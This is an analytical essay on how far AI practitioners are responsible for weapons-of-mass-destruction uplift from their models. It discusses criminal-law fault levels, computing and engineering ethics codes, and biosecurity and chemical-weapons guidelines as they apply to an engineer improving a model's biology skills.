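# Knowingly Contributing to Weapons-of-Mass-Destruction Uplift from AI: The Professional Duty and How It Is Assessed

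## Uplift, contribution and fault: the terms of the question

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at biology and chemistry. Most people who use that ability want to learn something or find a drug, but a few might want a weapon. The practitioners who build, test and release these models therefore have to ask what they owe to everyone else when their ordinary work could make somebody more able to kill on a large scale, and how much that duty depends on whether they knew it could. Scientists in weapons-related fields faced the same question long before them.

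Suppose an engineer at a company that trains a general model spends a year making it better at laboratory biology. She gathers experts' answers to questions about failed experiments and trains the model on them, and its scores rise. She and her managers want customers in drug discovery. Later the company's testers report that a person with little training might get further towards a biological weapon with this model than without it. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has tried to use it that way. Has she done something wrong?

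Whether she contributed is a question about causes, and it helps to ask it first. Hundreds of people work on a large model, and the worrying skill may come from a general gain in reasoning that has little to do with her data. The company could learn a good deal by training a version without her data and comparing the two. She might point out that a colleague would have done the same work if she had refused. That bears on how much difference she made, though less clearly on whether she took part.

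Whether the model gives uplift is a separate question about the model and its users. Researchers could answer it by experiment without knowing anything about the engineer.

It also matters what she knew, or ought to have known, and when. During that year she knew that she was making the model better at biology. If she starts on the next version after reading the testers' report, she does the same work, but her state of mind is different because she knows more.

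The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If the model gives no uplift, someone who worked on it has helped nobody towards a weapon, however careless she was. A colleague who worked only on the model's French may have read every test result and still have contributed almost nothing to any uplift. The hard cases involve someone who contributed to a model that gives uplift and had some idea that it did.

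### Uplift over a baseline

"Weapons of mass destruction" usually means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison people; biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things make; radiological weapons scatter radioactive material; nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. The evidence about AI covers some of these weapons better than others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, devotes a chapter to biological and chemical risks and notes that evaluators have paid less attention to the chemical ones.

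Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to make or use such a weapon that is due to an AI system, compared with what the same person could do without it. What the person could do without it is the baseline, usually an internet search. A group of researchers who studied novices, whom Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes, asked whether models "enable humans to perform better than with internet-only resources". As a formula:

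uplift = P(success with the model and the internet) − P(success with the internet alone)

Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, and 10 finish it. Another 100 attempt it with both the search engine and the model, and 16 finish. The uplift on that task is six percentage points, regardless of how the model scores on a biology exam.

Exam scores are much easier to collect, but they can overstate or understate uplift. According to Bengio and colleagues, one study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. According to the same chapter, some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Language models also frequently gave incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study with novices, according to an analysis by the research groups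 SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises. Scores may also understate uplift, because a test of one model at a time can miss what a person could do with several tools together.

The definition also leaves open choices that affect how much uplift is measured, including whose ability to measure. A trained virologist may not need the help that gets a novice past an obstacle, and something that saves the virologist a month may be useless to the novice. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or trained specialists.

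A developer also has to decide what to count in the baseline. Once a rival's model offers similar help to the public, the developer can compare its own model with internet search alone or with internet search plus the rival's model. The second comparison will probably give a smaller figure. If every developer used it, each could truthfully report a small uplift while the help available to everyone kept growing. Developers therefore have good reason to report the comparison with internet search every time, even when the other is also informative.

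Uplift also depends on safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Testing the model without safeguards measures its capability, while testing the public product measures what a stranger can get out of it. Our engineer added to the model's capability, but how much of that addition a stranger can use depends on filters other people built.

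Some uplift is trivial, such as the little that a better search engine gives. Uplift is material if it is large enough, under a stated rule, to change a decision about a model. Sometimes there is no stated rule. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" in an exploratory test of how much simulated laboratory work a model could do alone.

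### Dual use

A skill is dual-use when it serves both medicine and weapons. The engineer's work is dual-use because a vaccine researcher or someone developing a weapon could use the same model to find out why an experiment failed. Developers test for both medical and weapons-related capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which describes a life-science model, covers topics from medicinal chemistry and genomics to biological and chemical risk.

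Safeguards that block harmful uses of AI also block some legitimate ones. In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because its safeguards were stopping too much harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This presumably still kept some virologists from using the model for legitimate research.

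Because the engineer's work is dual-use, her good purpose is weak evidence of what it will make possible. But the medical benefit is real, and it counts in judging whether the risk she took was justified.

### Why the question is live in 2026

Some developers now treat their own models as able to help people make known weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it was treating Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its term for help with making weapons that already exist, and that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated 1 September, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the High level for biological and chemical capabilities,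 according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes Anthropic's account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. None of this shows that anyone has built a weapon with a model's help. The ratings are companies' judgements of their own products, and Bengio and colleagues, writing in February, called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed because earlier studies had found little or no effect and a more recent one had found a substantial effect. Still, an engineer at one of these companies can now read in her employer's own publications that the danger may be real, which makes it much harder for her to say that she never thought of it.

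### Four levels of fault

The most useful vocabulary for her state of mind comes from criminal law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model for US legislatures, without legal force of its own. Section 2.02 was meant to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. Many states adopted the idea. England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions show the Code's influence. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is one such provision and uses the Code's four terms.

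| Level | State of mind under section 2.02 | An example from AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object. | An engineer removes a model's biology safeguards because he wants a certain group to succeed in making a weapon. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the nature of the conduct and of the relevant circumstances, and aware that the result is practically certain. | A sales manager, who cares only about the fee, gives a customer the unguarded model although he is practically certain that the customer will make a weapon with its help. |
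| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | A product lead reads that the model could help a novice with a weapon, sees that the safeguards do not work, and releases it anyway to keep to a launch date. |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and is not. | A researcher publishes a powerful biology model without its ever occurring to her to check for misuse, when any competent colleague would have checked. |

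Someone who acts knowingly thinks a result such as a weapon is practically certain, while someone who acts recklessly thinks there is a substantial risk of it. Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person is aware of the risk. The product lead saw the risk and went ahead, whereas the researcher never saw it.

Both of the lower levels carry two further conditions. The risk must be unjustifiable, so a model's medical value counts in its makers' favour. The person's conduct, or failure to notice the risk, must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. Negligence in a civil suit requires only a failure to take reasonable care, so a practitioner can be negligent in that sense and still fall well short of negligence under the Code. Where a statute names no level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is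 a ground for conviction only if the legislature has specified it.

Whether the engineer contributed *knowingly* depends on what she has to have known. The Code divides an offence into elements, which may concern a person's conduct, the circumstances around it or its result. She knows that she is making a model better at biology. Having read the test report, she may also know that the model gives novices uplift, since under the Code awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge of a fact (a rule lawyers connect with willful blindness). But she is far from practically certain that somebody will make a weapon. She might therefore break a rule against knowingly contributing to uplift, but she would not break one against knowingly contributing to a weapon. People who argue about "knowing contribution" without specifying which of these they mean will misunderstand each other.

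Real statutes have the same problem. Under section 2.02(4), when a statute sets a level of fault without specifying which elements it covers, that level applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. England's article identifies specific problems that this provision has created in the case law. A rule for AI practitioners would be better if it specified, for each element, how much the person must have known.

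### Moral, professional and legal duty

A moral duty binds the engineer as a person, even if no one has written it down, and she keeps it if she changes jobs. A professional duty comes with her role or with a pledge she has signed. A code of conduct usually sets it out, and a professional body or employer imposes any penalty for a breach. Civil liability means that a court can order her or her company to compensate someone, which in a negligence case requires a person who has suffered harm and a link between the harm and the lack of care. Criminal liability means punishment by the state. It requires an offence already defined in law and, with some exceptions, one of the four levels of fault.

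Suppose she reads the test report, suspects that her managers will bury it, and says nothing. Many people would think she had done wrong. If she belongs to a professional body whose code tells members to report serious risks, she has probably broken it. A negligence suit would fail for now because nobody has been harmed. Section 2.01(3) of the Code allows criminal punishment for a mere failure to act only where the law defining the offence expressly provides for it or where the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A professional body's reporting rule is not obviously such a duty.

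A person can also be legally guilty without deserving any moral blame. Section 2.05 allows absolute liability, which requires none of the four levels of fault, for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

The four levels are still useful outside the courts because they describe states of mind, which don't depend on who is judging them. A professional body can decide to punish recklessness with expulsion and negligence with a warning, without accusing anyone of a crime.

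Her employer is a separate party. In the Code, "person" includes a corporation where relevant, so a prosecutor could in principle look at the company, the engineer or both. The company decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and she may have no say in either. The testers know the results, she knows which data went into training, and possibly nobody has connected the two. Her good faith therefore does not clear the company, and the company's files do not show what she knew or intended.

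The engineer may not even be able to find out what her last year of work on the model did. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes withhold their results on biological and chemical risk entirely because the results are sensitive. If a company applies the same caution to its own staff, she could work on the model for another year without knowing. What she ought to have known would then depend partly on whether she could have asked someone who was free to answer.

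## What general computing codes require of practitioners

An engineer who improves an AI model's abilities in biology has already agreed to a code of conduct if she belongs to a professional society. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, adopted its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018 and published it in a booklet with worked cases (ACM, 2018). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted an adaptation in January 2019. The passages relevant to uplift are the same in both codes, except that AAAI changed "computing professional" to "AI professional". Both societies hope their codes will guide everyone in the field, including students, but only members have committed to following them.

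Most of the rules contain the word "should". In *ACM Code of Ethics*, a Communications of the ACM article about the third draft, the drafters counted 76 uses of "should" and three of "must". The drafters preferred "should" because principles can conflict, and a professional who "must" follow two conflicting principles would break the Code whatever she did. But two instructions that bear on weapons use "must" in the final text, though by the drafters' count neither did in the third draft. Professionals must report any issue that might result in major risk, and they must tell the employer or client if they lack expertise that a job needs.

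Seven principles bear most directly on uplift.

| Principle | Duty | Who owes it | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Avoid harm and report signs of risk | Every professional | Intent, for harm that is part of the design; care and signs of possible harm, for the rest |
| 1.7 | Keep confidences, unless they are evidence of a violation | Every professional | What the information shows |
| 2.5 | Evaluate systems; keep reassessing unpredictable ones or do not deploy them | Every professional, and testers most of all | Care |
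| 2.6 | Evaluate a work assignment and decide whether to do it | The person who would do the work | Her own judgement, and so what she knows or can find out |
| 2.9 | Secure systems against misuse, and consider not building them | People who design and implement systems | Foreseeability |
| 3.4 | Run the organisation by policies that fit the Code | Leaders above all | Deliberate or negligent violation |
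| 3.7 | Take care of systems that society depends on | Leaders above all; everyone, where standards of care are missing | The system's place in society, and care |

### Harm, warnings and secrets

Principle 1.2 of the ACM code, "Avoid harm", covers negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. If a system is intended to cause some harm, the people responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. The drafters reworked this passage after respondents pointed out that some military and police systems exist partly to cause harm. ACM members may therefore work on weapons if they can justify the harm.

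Our engineer intended no harm. Those responsible for unintended harm must still undo or mitigate it as far as possible, even if they were doing an assigned job and whether or not they foresaw it. But this duty begins once the harm has happened, and nobody can undo an attack that has killed people, so the preventive parts of 1.2 matter more for weapons. Professionals should follow generally accepted best practices so as not to harm others "indirectly or unintentionally", which is how a model's makers would harm the victims of somebody else's weapon.

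Professionals also have to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". This threshold is much lower than the *Model Penal Code*'s for knowledge or even recklessness, because a sign of possible harm is enough. The testers' report on the engineer's model would qualify, and a colleague's remark that the model had become worryingly good at something probably would too. The duty applies only if the engineer has noticed the sign. She should also assess the situation before she reports, because "capricious or misguided" reports can do harm too. If her leaders then fail to act, whistle-blowing "may be necessary".

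At that point, principle 1.7 may restrict what she can disclose. Under it, professionals should protect trade secrets, research data and other confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's regulations or the Code. They should then disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A test result that shows uplift isn't by itself evidence of a violation. But if her managers conceal the result, they have probably violated 1.2 and 2.5, and documents that prove it fall within the exception. Neither code lists the appropriate authorities.

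ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons goes further than the wording of 1.7. It concerns Q Industries, a fictional defence contractor that agrees, after secret meetings with several governments, to add lethal responses to its autonomous vehicles. Several engineers resign and plan to speak out. Some had already warned that the company's non-lethal systems had too little protection against tampering. Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM says the engineers are right to raise public awareness and are ethically justified in breaking the agreements. It also considers the lawsuit justified and says the engineers must accept the consequences.

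Someone who leaves an AI company over weapons uplift could rely on that case, but she would have to be more careful about what she published. Telling the public that a company has ignored its own testers is different from publishing the technical content of the tests, which might help someone make a weapon. That seems a good reason to disclose the technical details only to "appropriate authorities".

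### Evaluating a system and deciding whether to build it

Under principle 2.5, professionals have a duty to give employers, users and the public thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their possible risks. They should take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they need to reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it.

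Clause 2.5 is further from a knowledge standard than any other clause in the two codes. A developer who honestly can't tell whether a model gives uplift would not break a rule against knowing contribution, but under 2.5 that uncertainty creates a duty to keep testing.

The drafters said they had added guidance to 2.5 on releasing self-modifying systems. It makes more sense to read "evolves in use" as also covering chatbots, because users connect a model to new tools and find better ways of prompting it, which changes what they can do with it even if the model stays the same. But a developer could argue that the phrase excludes a chatbot, since it doesn't ordinarily rewrite itself after release. A more serious weakness is that the clause doesn't define "reliably" or "frequently", so a company that retests once a year and one that retests every month could both claim to comply.

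A privacy case in ACM's booklet is quite close to uplift, and it suggests that ACM meant the code to cover harm done by strangers. Quinn, a member of a medical research team, has built a tool that links three sets of anonymous or public data. After finding a bug, Quinn suggests releasing the source code so that others can look for more. Quinn's purpose is good, and there is no sign that anybody plans to misuse the tool. ACM still treats the release as a risk, because someone else could use the code to identify the people in the data. Citing Principles 1.2 and 2.5, among others, it says that the team should consult its ethics board before releasing anything and that Quinn should consider sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms. If a researcher has to think about what strangers might do with a data-linking tool, the developer of a biology model presumably does too.

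Under Principle 2.9, which covers security, professionals should protect systems against accidental and intentional misuse and keep monitoring them after release, because threats change. Where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable", the best option "may be to not implement the system". This applies to predictable misuse even if nobody predicted it.

Principle 2.9 of the ACM Code says that when misuse or harm is predictable, the best option "may" be not to implement the system, but how predictable misuse is depends on whether a request for help is enough to count. If millions of people can use a model, a few will predictably ask it for help with a weapon, so if requests count, 2.9 applies to every general chatbot. It is far less predictable that one of those people will succeed because of the model. In either case, the word "may" leaves the decision to the professional. The same principle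 also counts against heavy-handed safeguards, since it says professionals should discourage security precautions that inhibit legitimate use. Anthropic could have cited that sentence when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters, and a critic could have cited the sentence about predictable misuse.

Principle 2.6, "Perform work only in areas of competence", requires professionals to evaluate an assignment's "feasibility and advisability" as well as their own ability to do it. The last sentence of the guidance makes the individual's ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on it. This gives an engineer a strong basis for refusing, although the codes cannot stop her employer from dismissing her. Because the principle leaves the decision to the individual without specifying what it should be, a colleague who thinks hard about the same assignment and accepts it has also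 followed 2.6.

### What leaders owe

Section 3 of the codes is mainly for leaders, but ACM and AAAI define a leader broadly, as any member of a group who has influence or has educational or managerial responsibilities. A senior researcher whose advice determines what goes into a training run is probably a leader even if nobody reports to her.

Under Principle 3.4, the only one of the seven that mentions negligence, it is "ethically unacceptable" to set up processes that "deliberately or negligently" break the Code's principles or "tend to enable" others to break them. "Negligently" must describe the people who set up the process, since a process has no state of mind. Neither society defines the word, but the civil standard of reasonable care fits a code of ethics better than the *Model Penal Code*'s standard of gross deviation. Principle 3.4 presumably also covers knowledge and recklessness,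 which lie between deliberate and negligent fault, because it would be odd to condemn a careless manager and excuse one who saw the risk.

No word about fault qualifies the phrase "tend to enable". Suppose a company pays its teams a bonus for meeting launch dates, and testers learn to keep their worries to themselves. The managers may have taken ordinary care when they designed the bonus, but it still tends to enable violations of 1.2 and 2.5. If the testers never learn which data went into a model and the engineer never sees their results, each may have behaved well, but the person who arranged the work that way would still have to justify it under 3.4.

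Principle 3.7 applies when a system becomes part of the infrastructure of society, as general chatbots arguably have. Leaders then have to monitor how society uses the system and set policies for fair access, "including for those who may have been excluded". A developer that reserves its strongest biology model for approved institutions would have to justify that restriction, though preventing mass death seems a sufficient reason if the approval process is fair. The last sentence of 3.7 applies to professionals generally. Where appropriate standards of care do not exist, they "have a duty to ensure they are developed". If an engineer's field has no accepted way to screen training data for weapons risks, she therefore can't use that as an excuse, because she shares a duty to help create one.

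### The engineering societies and a certifier

Engineers in older fields have similar rules, some of them stricter. The IEEE, an international society that grew out of electrical and electronics engineering, has a short code written as a members' pledge. In the version reproduced by Idaho State University, which includes revisions through June 2020, members accept "a personal obligation" to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public, and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". "Might endanger" sets about as low a threshold for disclosure as ACM's "signs", and "promptly" adds a loose time limit, but that sentence does not specify whom to tell.

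NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, revised its code in July 2019. Its rules use "shall", and several have a definite trigger:

- If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer shall notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.
- Engineers shall not go into business with anyone they *believe* to be engaged in a fraudulent or dishonest enterprise.
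- Engineers "having knowledge of any alleged violation" of the code shall report it to professional bodies and, where relevant, to public authorities.
- If an employer insists on plans that do not conform to engineering standards, engineers shall notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

Knowledge does appear in this list, but the engineer needs to know only of an *alleged* violation, which is much easier than knowing that a violation took place. NSPE's main confidentiality rule has an exception for whatever the law or the code authorises or requires, so an engineer can notify an authority about a danger to life without breaking the rule. Engineers may seek indemnity for claims arising from their practice, but not for gross negligence. They may not use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts, so an employee cannot excuse such an act by saying that the company decided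 on it.

The duty to withdraw in NSPE's code depends on there being engineering standards to depart from, and the code assumes that state registration laws exist. AI engineering has no comparable registration system. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession with a duty to the public welfare, and moving control over information and system design from companies to engineers. Until something like that happens, an AI engineer can avoid NSPE's rules by not joining.

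The rule that sounds closest to a ban on contributing to weapons comes from the Artificial Intelligence Board of America (ARTiBA), which certifies AI professionals. Under its *Code of Ethics*, credential holders should avoid "AI projects that demonstrably contribute to large-scale harm". The rule applies whatever the practitioner knew, but it requires a demonstrable contribution to harm, which makes it weaker than it looks. Until someone uses a weapon, there is no large-scale harm to which a project could have contributed. An experiment might demonstrate that a model helps novices with a stand-in task, but a practitioner could reply that this is not harm. ARTiBA's duty to speak up against "unsafe implementations", even when doing so is difficult, is more useful before any harm occurs.

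### A request to add weapons-relevant data

Suppose the engineer's manager asks her to add expert material to the next training run. The material would please customers in drug discovery, but a colleague mentions that parts of it might also help somebody make a weapon.

She builds models and has no training in biosecurity, so she can't tell whether the colleague is right. Under 2.6 she must say so, and her employer can then find someone who knows. Under 1.2 the colleague's remark is a sign of risk, and she should report it once she has checked that it isn't idle. Principle 2.5 gives her reason to ask for a pre-release comparison of the model with and without the material. If the comparison shows a worrying difference and the company plans to offer the model to the public, misuse is predictable, and under 2.9 she and her colleagues should consider leaving the material out.

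Her manager has duties too. If the company has no procedure for screening training data, and any competent manager would have seen the need for one, 3.4 applies to whoever was responsible. If it has a procedure and the manager skips it, he also breaks principle 2.3, which requires professionals to follow their organisation's policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification.

None of these clauses forbids her to add the material. She might accept because she concludes that the medical benefit is large and the safeguards are good, while another engineer might refuse. Both could be acting within the ACM and AAAI codes, provided they had looked into the risk and reported it. An engineer who adds the material without asking anyone breaks the codes, even if she never knew what was in it.

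The purpose of the request also matters. A safety team might want the same material to train a filter that recognises dangerous questions. The codes can allow this use because their requirements depend on consequences and justification, whereas a flat ban on weapons-relevant data would need an exception for it.

If a practitioner objects and her manager overrules her, the codes differ more. An NSPE member who thought lives were in danger would have to notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. An IEEE member would have to disclose the danger promptly. An ACM or AAAI member "may" need to blow the whistle. A practitioner certified by ARTiBA should speak up, but would have to leave the project only if the project demonstrably contributed to large-scale harm.

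### No mention of the weapons, or of "knowingly"

Neither the ACM code nor the AAAI code mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or uses the word "knowingly". No known code for AI practitioners from 2025 or 2026 mentions these weapons or uses "knowingly" in a duty not to contribute to uplift, though one may exist.

Some recent texts come close to stating this duty. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists all four kinds of weapon, along with high-yield explosives, and counts a response as unacceptable if it will "enable, encourage, or endorse" making them. But it sets a standard for what models produce and gives the people who build them no duties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* gives developers the duty to assess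 capabilities before release. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rules out AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction, which is a different danger from a person getting help to make one. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* quotes a statement by Anthropic that uses the word "knowingly", in which the company says it "will not knowingly provide a product" that endangers American soldiers and civilians, but this is a company's promise about fully autonomous weapons.

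Several people have also proposed oaths. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, draws on her experience as a surgeon. Gams (2025), in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers*, gives concrete examples of ethical dilemmas because he finds existing codes vague. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is a public draft from a group at Oxford, which intends to open it for people to take formally. These oaths are proposals, and professional societies do not hold engineers to them.

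ACM's drafters kept particular technologies out of the code so that its wording would still apply to whatever came next, which was sensible given that the previous code dated from 1992. Some respondents complained that phrases such as "the public good" were too vague to mean anything. The drafters replied that a code for a worldwide readership needed broad terms. That reply is less convincing for weapons of mass destruction, because hardly anyone disputes that helping a stranger make one is bad.

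Naming the weapons would probably help, at least by giving guidance to an engineer who searched the code for it. Adding "knowingly" is riskier. A member's duties currently begin when there are signs of risk or when misuse is predictable, and a rule against knowingly contributing to uplift might lead her to think she had no duty to act until she had proof. A professional society that wanted such a rule could avoid this by stating that the duties to evaluate and report still apply to members who do not know they are contributing.

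## Codes and pledges written about weapons

Computing societies' codes don't mention weapons, but scientists whose work is closer to weapons have written codes that do. In 2015, chemists drafted *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Biologists have had the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines since 2021, when China's ambassador sent the full text to the United Nations (Zhang, 2021, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). In March 2024, researchers who use AI to design proteins published Responsible Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. In June 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies released the Asilomar Principles, which concern AI and nuclear and biological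 weapons.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who signed or adopted it | Review and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Guidelines | Experts from 24 countries | 37 named individuals; later, three international chemical organisations | No set review, no sanction |
| Tianjin Guidelines | The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University, with input from scientists in 21 countries | The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies | No set review, no sanction |
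| Protein designers' commitments | Researchers in the field, after a summit in October 2023 | 186 researchers by April 2025 | Signatories promise regular meetings and revision as needed; no sanction |
| Asilomar Principles | The secretariat of a conference of more than 100 experts | The secretariat | Open to refinement; no sanction |

Many of these endorsements commit no particular person or institution. According to OPCW's *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2022), the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry endorsed the Hague text in 2016, the chemical industry's international council in 2018, and the traders' association in 2022. A chemist at a member company has not personally promised anything. Six members of a steering committee signed the InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) for the Tianjin Guidelines, but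 their signatures do not bind the individual academies. People from governments and AI companies attended the Asilomar conference, but only the secretariat adopted the principles, so no government or company committed itself by attending.

The protein designers made promises as individuals about their own future work. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* notes that a signature does not imply an institution's endorsement. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the pledge, but his signature doesn't commit Microsoft.

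An employer could still attach a sanction to any of these texts. The Hague drafters explained in a footnote that they used "code" for everything from aspirational statements to rules an employer can enforce by contract. They wanted other bodies to copy their key elements into codes of both kinds. They also thought that a code "need not mention chemical weapons" to support the Convention's basic goals. That is a point in favour of the computing societies, though the drafters did want chemists themselves to know about the weapons.

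### Who owes the duty

The Hague Guidelines apply mainly to "chemistry practitioners", meaning anyone trained in chemistry and anyone else who deals with or handles chemicals. The term includes a chemist whom an AI company hires to write or check training answers, but probably not the engineer who turns those answers into a training set, unless she is also trained in chemistry.

Practitioners have a responsibility to "ensure" that nobody uses chemicals, equipment or facilities for illegal, harmful or destructive purposes. Those who supervise others must ensure it of the people under them too. This is a demanding standard, because someone can take every reasonable precaution and still fail to ensure a result. But it covers only physical things. For scientific knowledge, practitioners should work to prevent misuse and report any misuse to the relevant authorities. A chemist who learned that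 a stranger had got help towards a weapon from her company's model would therefore have to report it. If the company's testers had found only that a stranger could get such help, there would be no misuse to report yet. The ACM code would require a report earlier, when there are only signs of risk.

The Tianjin Guidelines do cover expertise. Under principle 9, institutions should ensure that nobody uses expertise, equipment or facilities for harmful purposes at any stage of bioscience work. Individual scientists have the softer duty to "guard against" malicious use. One sentence in principle 3 says that "measures should be taken" to prevent the misuse of biological products, data, expertise or equipment, but it doesn't specify who should take them. The guidelines also don't require scientists to report misuse, which is odd given that the chemists had included this duty six years earlier.

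Diplomacy may explain some of this softness, since governments that distrust each other can probably agree more easily on what scientists are "encouraged" to do than on whom to punish. The Tianjin text grew out of a proposal by China and Pakistan. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes how the drafters adapted it while working closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

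The protein designers' pledge is much clearer about who owes each duty, because the signatories wrote "we will" in front of each one. The signatories are mostly senior. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes them as scientists who lead research teams, and the institute invites other senior researchers to join. They promise to report research practices that concern them, such as someone's intent to use protein design for harm. A doctoral student in a signatory's laboratory has not made these promises, although her supervisor has promised to share the principles with new members of the field.

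The signatories' promise to evaluate software covers only "our protein design software", not a company's general chatbot. They also intend to assess how their tools "intersect with other technologies", which would presumably include a chatbot that operates the tools for someone who couldn't operate them alone.

The Asilomar Principles apply directly to the companies behind general chatbots. Under principle 4, "frontier AI developers", the companies that build the most capable models, "bear a special responsibility" for helping to anticipate and govern nuclear and biological risks. The conference's organisers, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), explain why in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published the same month. They argue that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but that a company can't judge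 these risks alone because it needs weapons experts to tell when a new capability creates a concrete danger. They also think the industry has often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models. They want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

That reasoning would apply to an individual who learns of a risk before her employer does, but principle 4 gives individuals no duties. The engineer who made her company's model better at laboratory biology therefore fits none of these texts well. She isn't a chemist, she may never have designed a protein, and the special responsibility belongs to her employer. The Tianjin Guidelines come closest, if her work makes her a scientist in their sense. In *Unpacking the concerns around AI and biotechnology*, a post on a UN disarmament office blog, Palayer proposes that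 AI practitioners write their own similar guidelines. That would be better than stretching the biologists' text to cover her.

### What a person has to have known

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to assist anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity. The Hague Ethical Guidelines quote that rule at the start, but the duties they give individuals mention neither purpose nor knowledge. Chemistry practitioners, teachers and policymakers "should be aware" that people can use chemicals as weapons. Under the Tianjin Guidelines, scientists "should be aware" that people can use biology for weapons too. This wording is close to the language of negligence. A biologist cannot defend herself by saying that she never thought about weapons, because she was supposed to think about them.

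However, she could meet this standard by sitting through one lecture on biological weapons, without ever connecting it to her own laboratory. Two other Tianjin principles are more demanding. Under principle 5, she should identify and manage potential risks and consider biosecurity "at all stages" of research. Under principle 7, she should be aware of the risks from deliberate misuse of *her* research. If the engineer followed these principles, she would ask about her training data before the training run instead of waiting for the testers' report.

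The final paragraph of the Tianjin guidelines states that they focus on preventing "intentional misuse". That can include misuse of a researcher's work by a stranger, so her own lack of harmful intent does not remove her duty to guard against it. The guidelines add that preventing unintentional harm is "equally important".

In the protein designers' first commitment, signatories promise not to do research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies". Under this wording, a researcher breaks the promise if her work is likely to have either effect, even if she has good intentions and does not know that the effect is likely. In practice, she has to estimate the likelihood herself, and no one else is required to check her estimate.

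The test also has trouble with unlikely disasters. Suppose a project is certain to save 500 lives and has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people:

expected net effect = 500 − (0.01 × 100,000) = −500 lives

On average the project does more harm than good. Yet there is a 99% chance that it will only save lives, so it isn't "likely" to cause overall harm in the ordinary sense of the word, and the pledge would allow a signatory to go ahead. She might still count as reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, since a small chance of enormous harm can arguably be a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The pledge would forbid the project if "likely to cause overall harm" meant "harmful on average", but most people would not read it that way.

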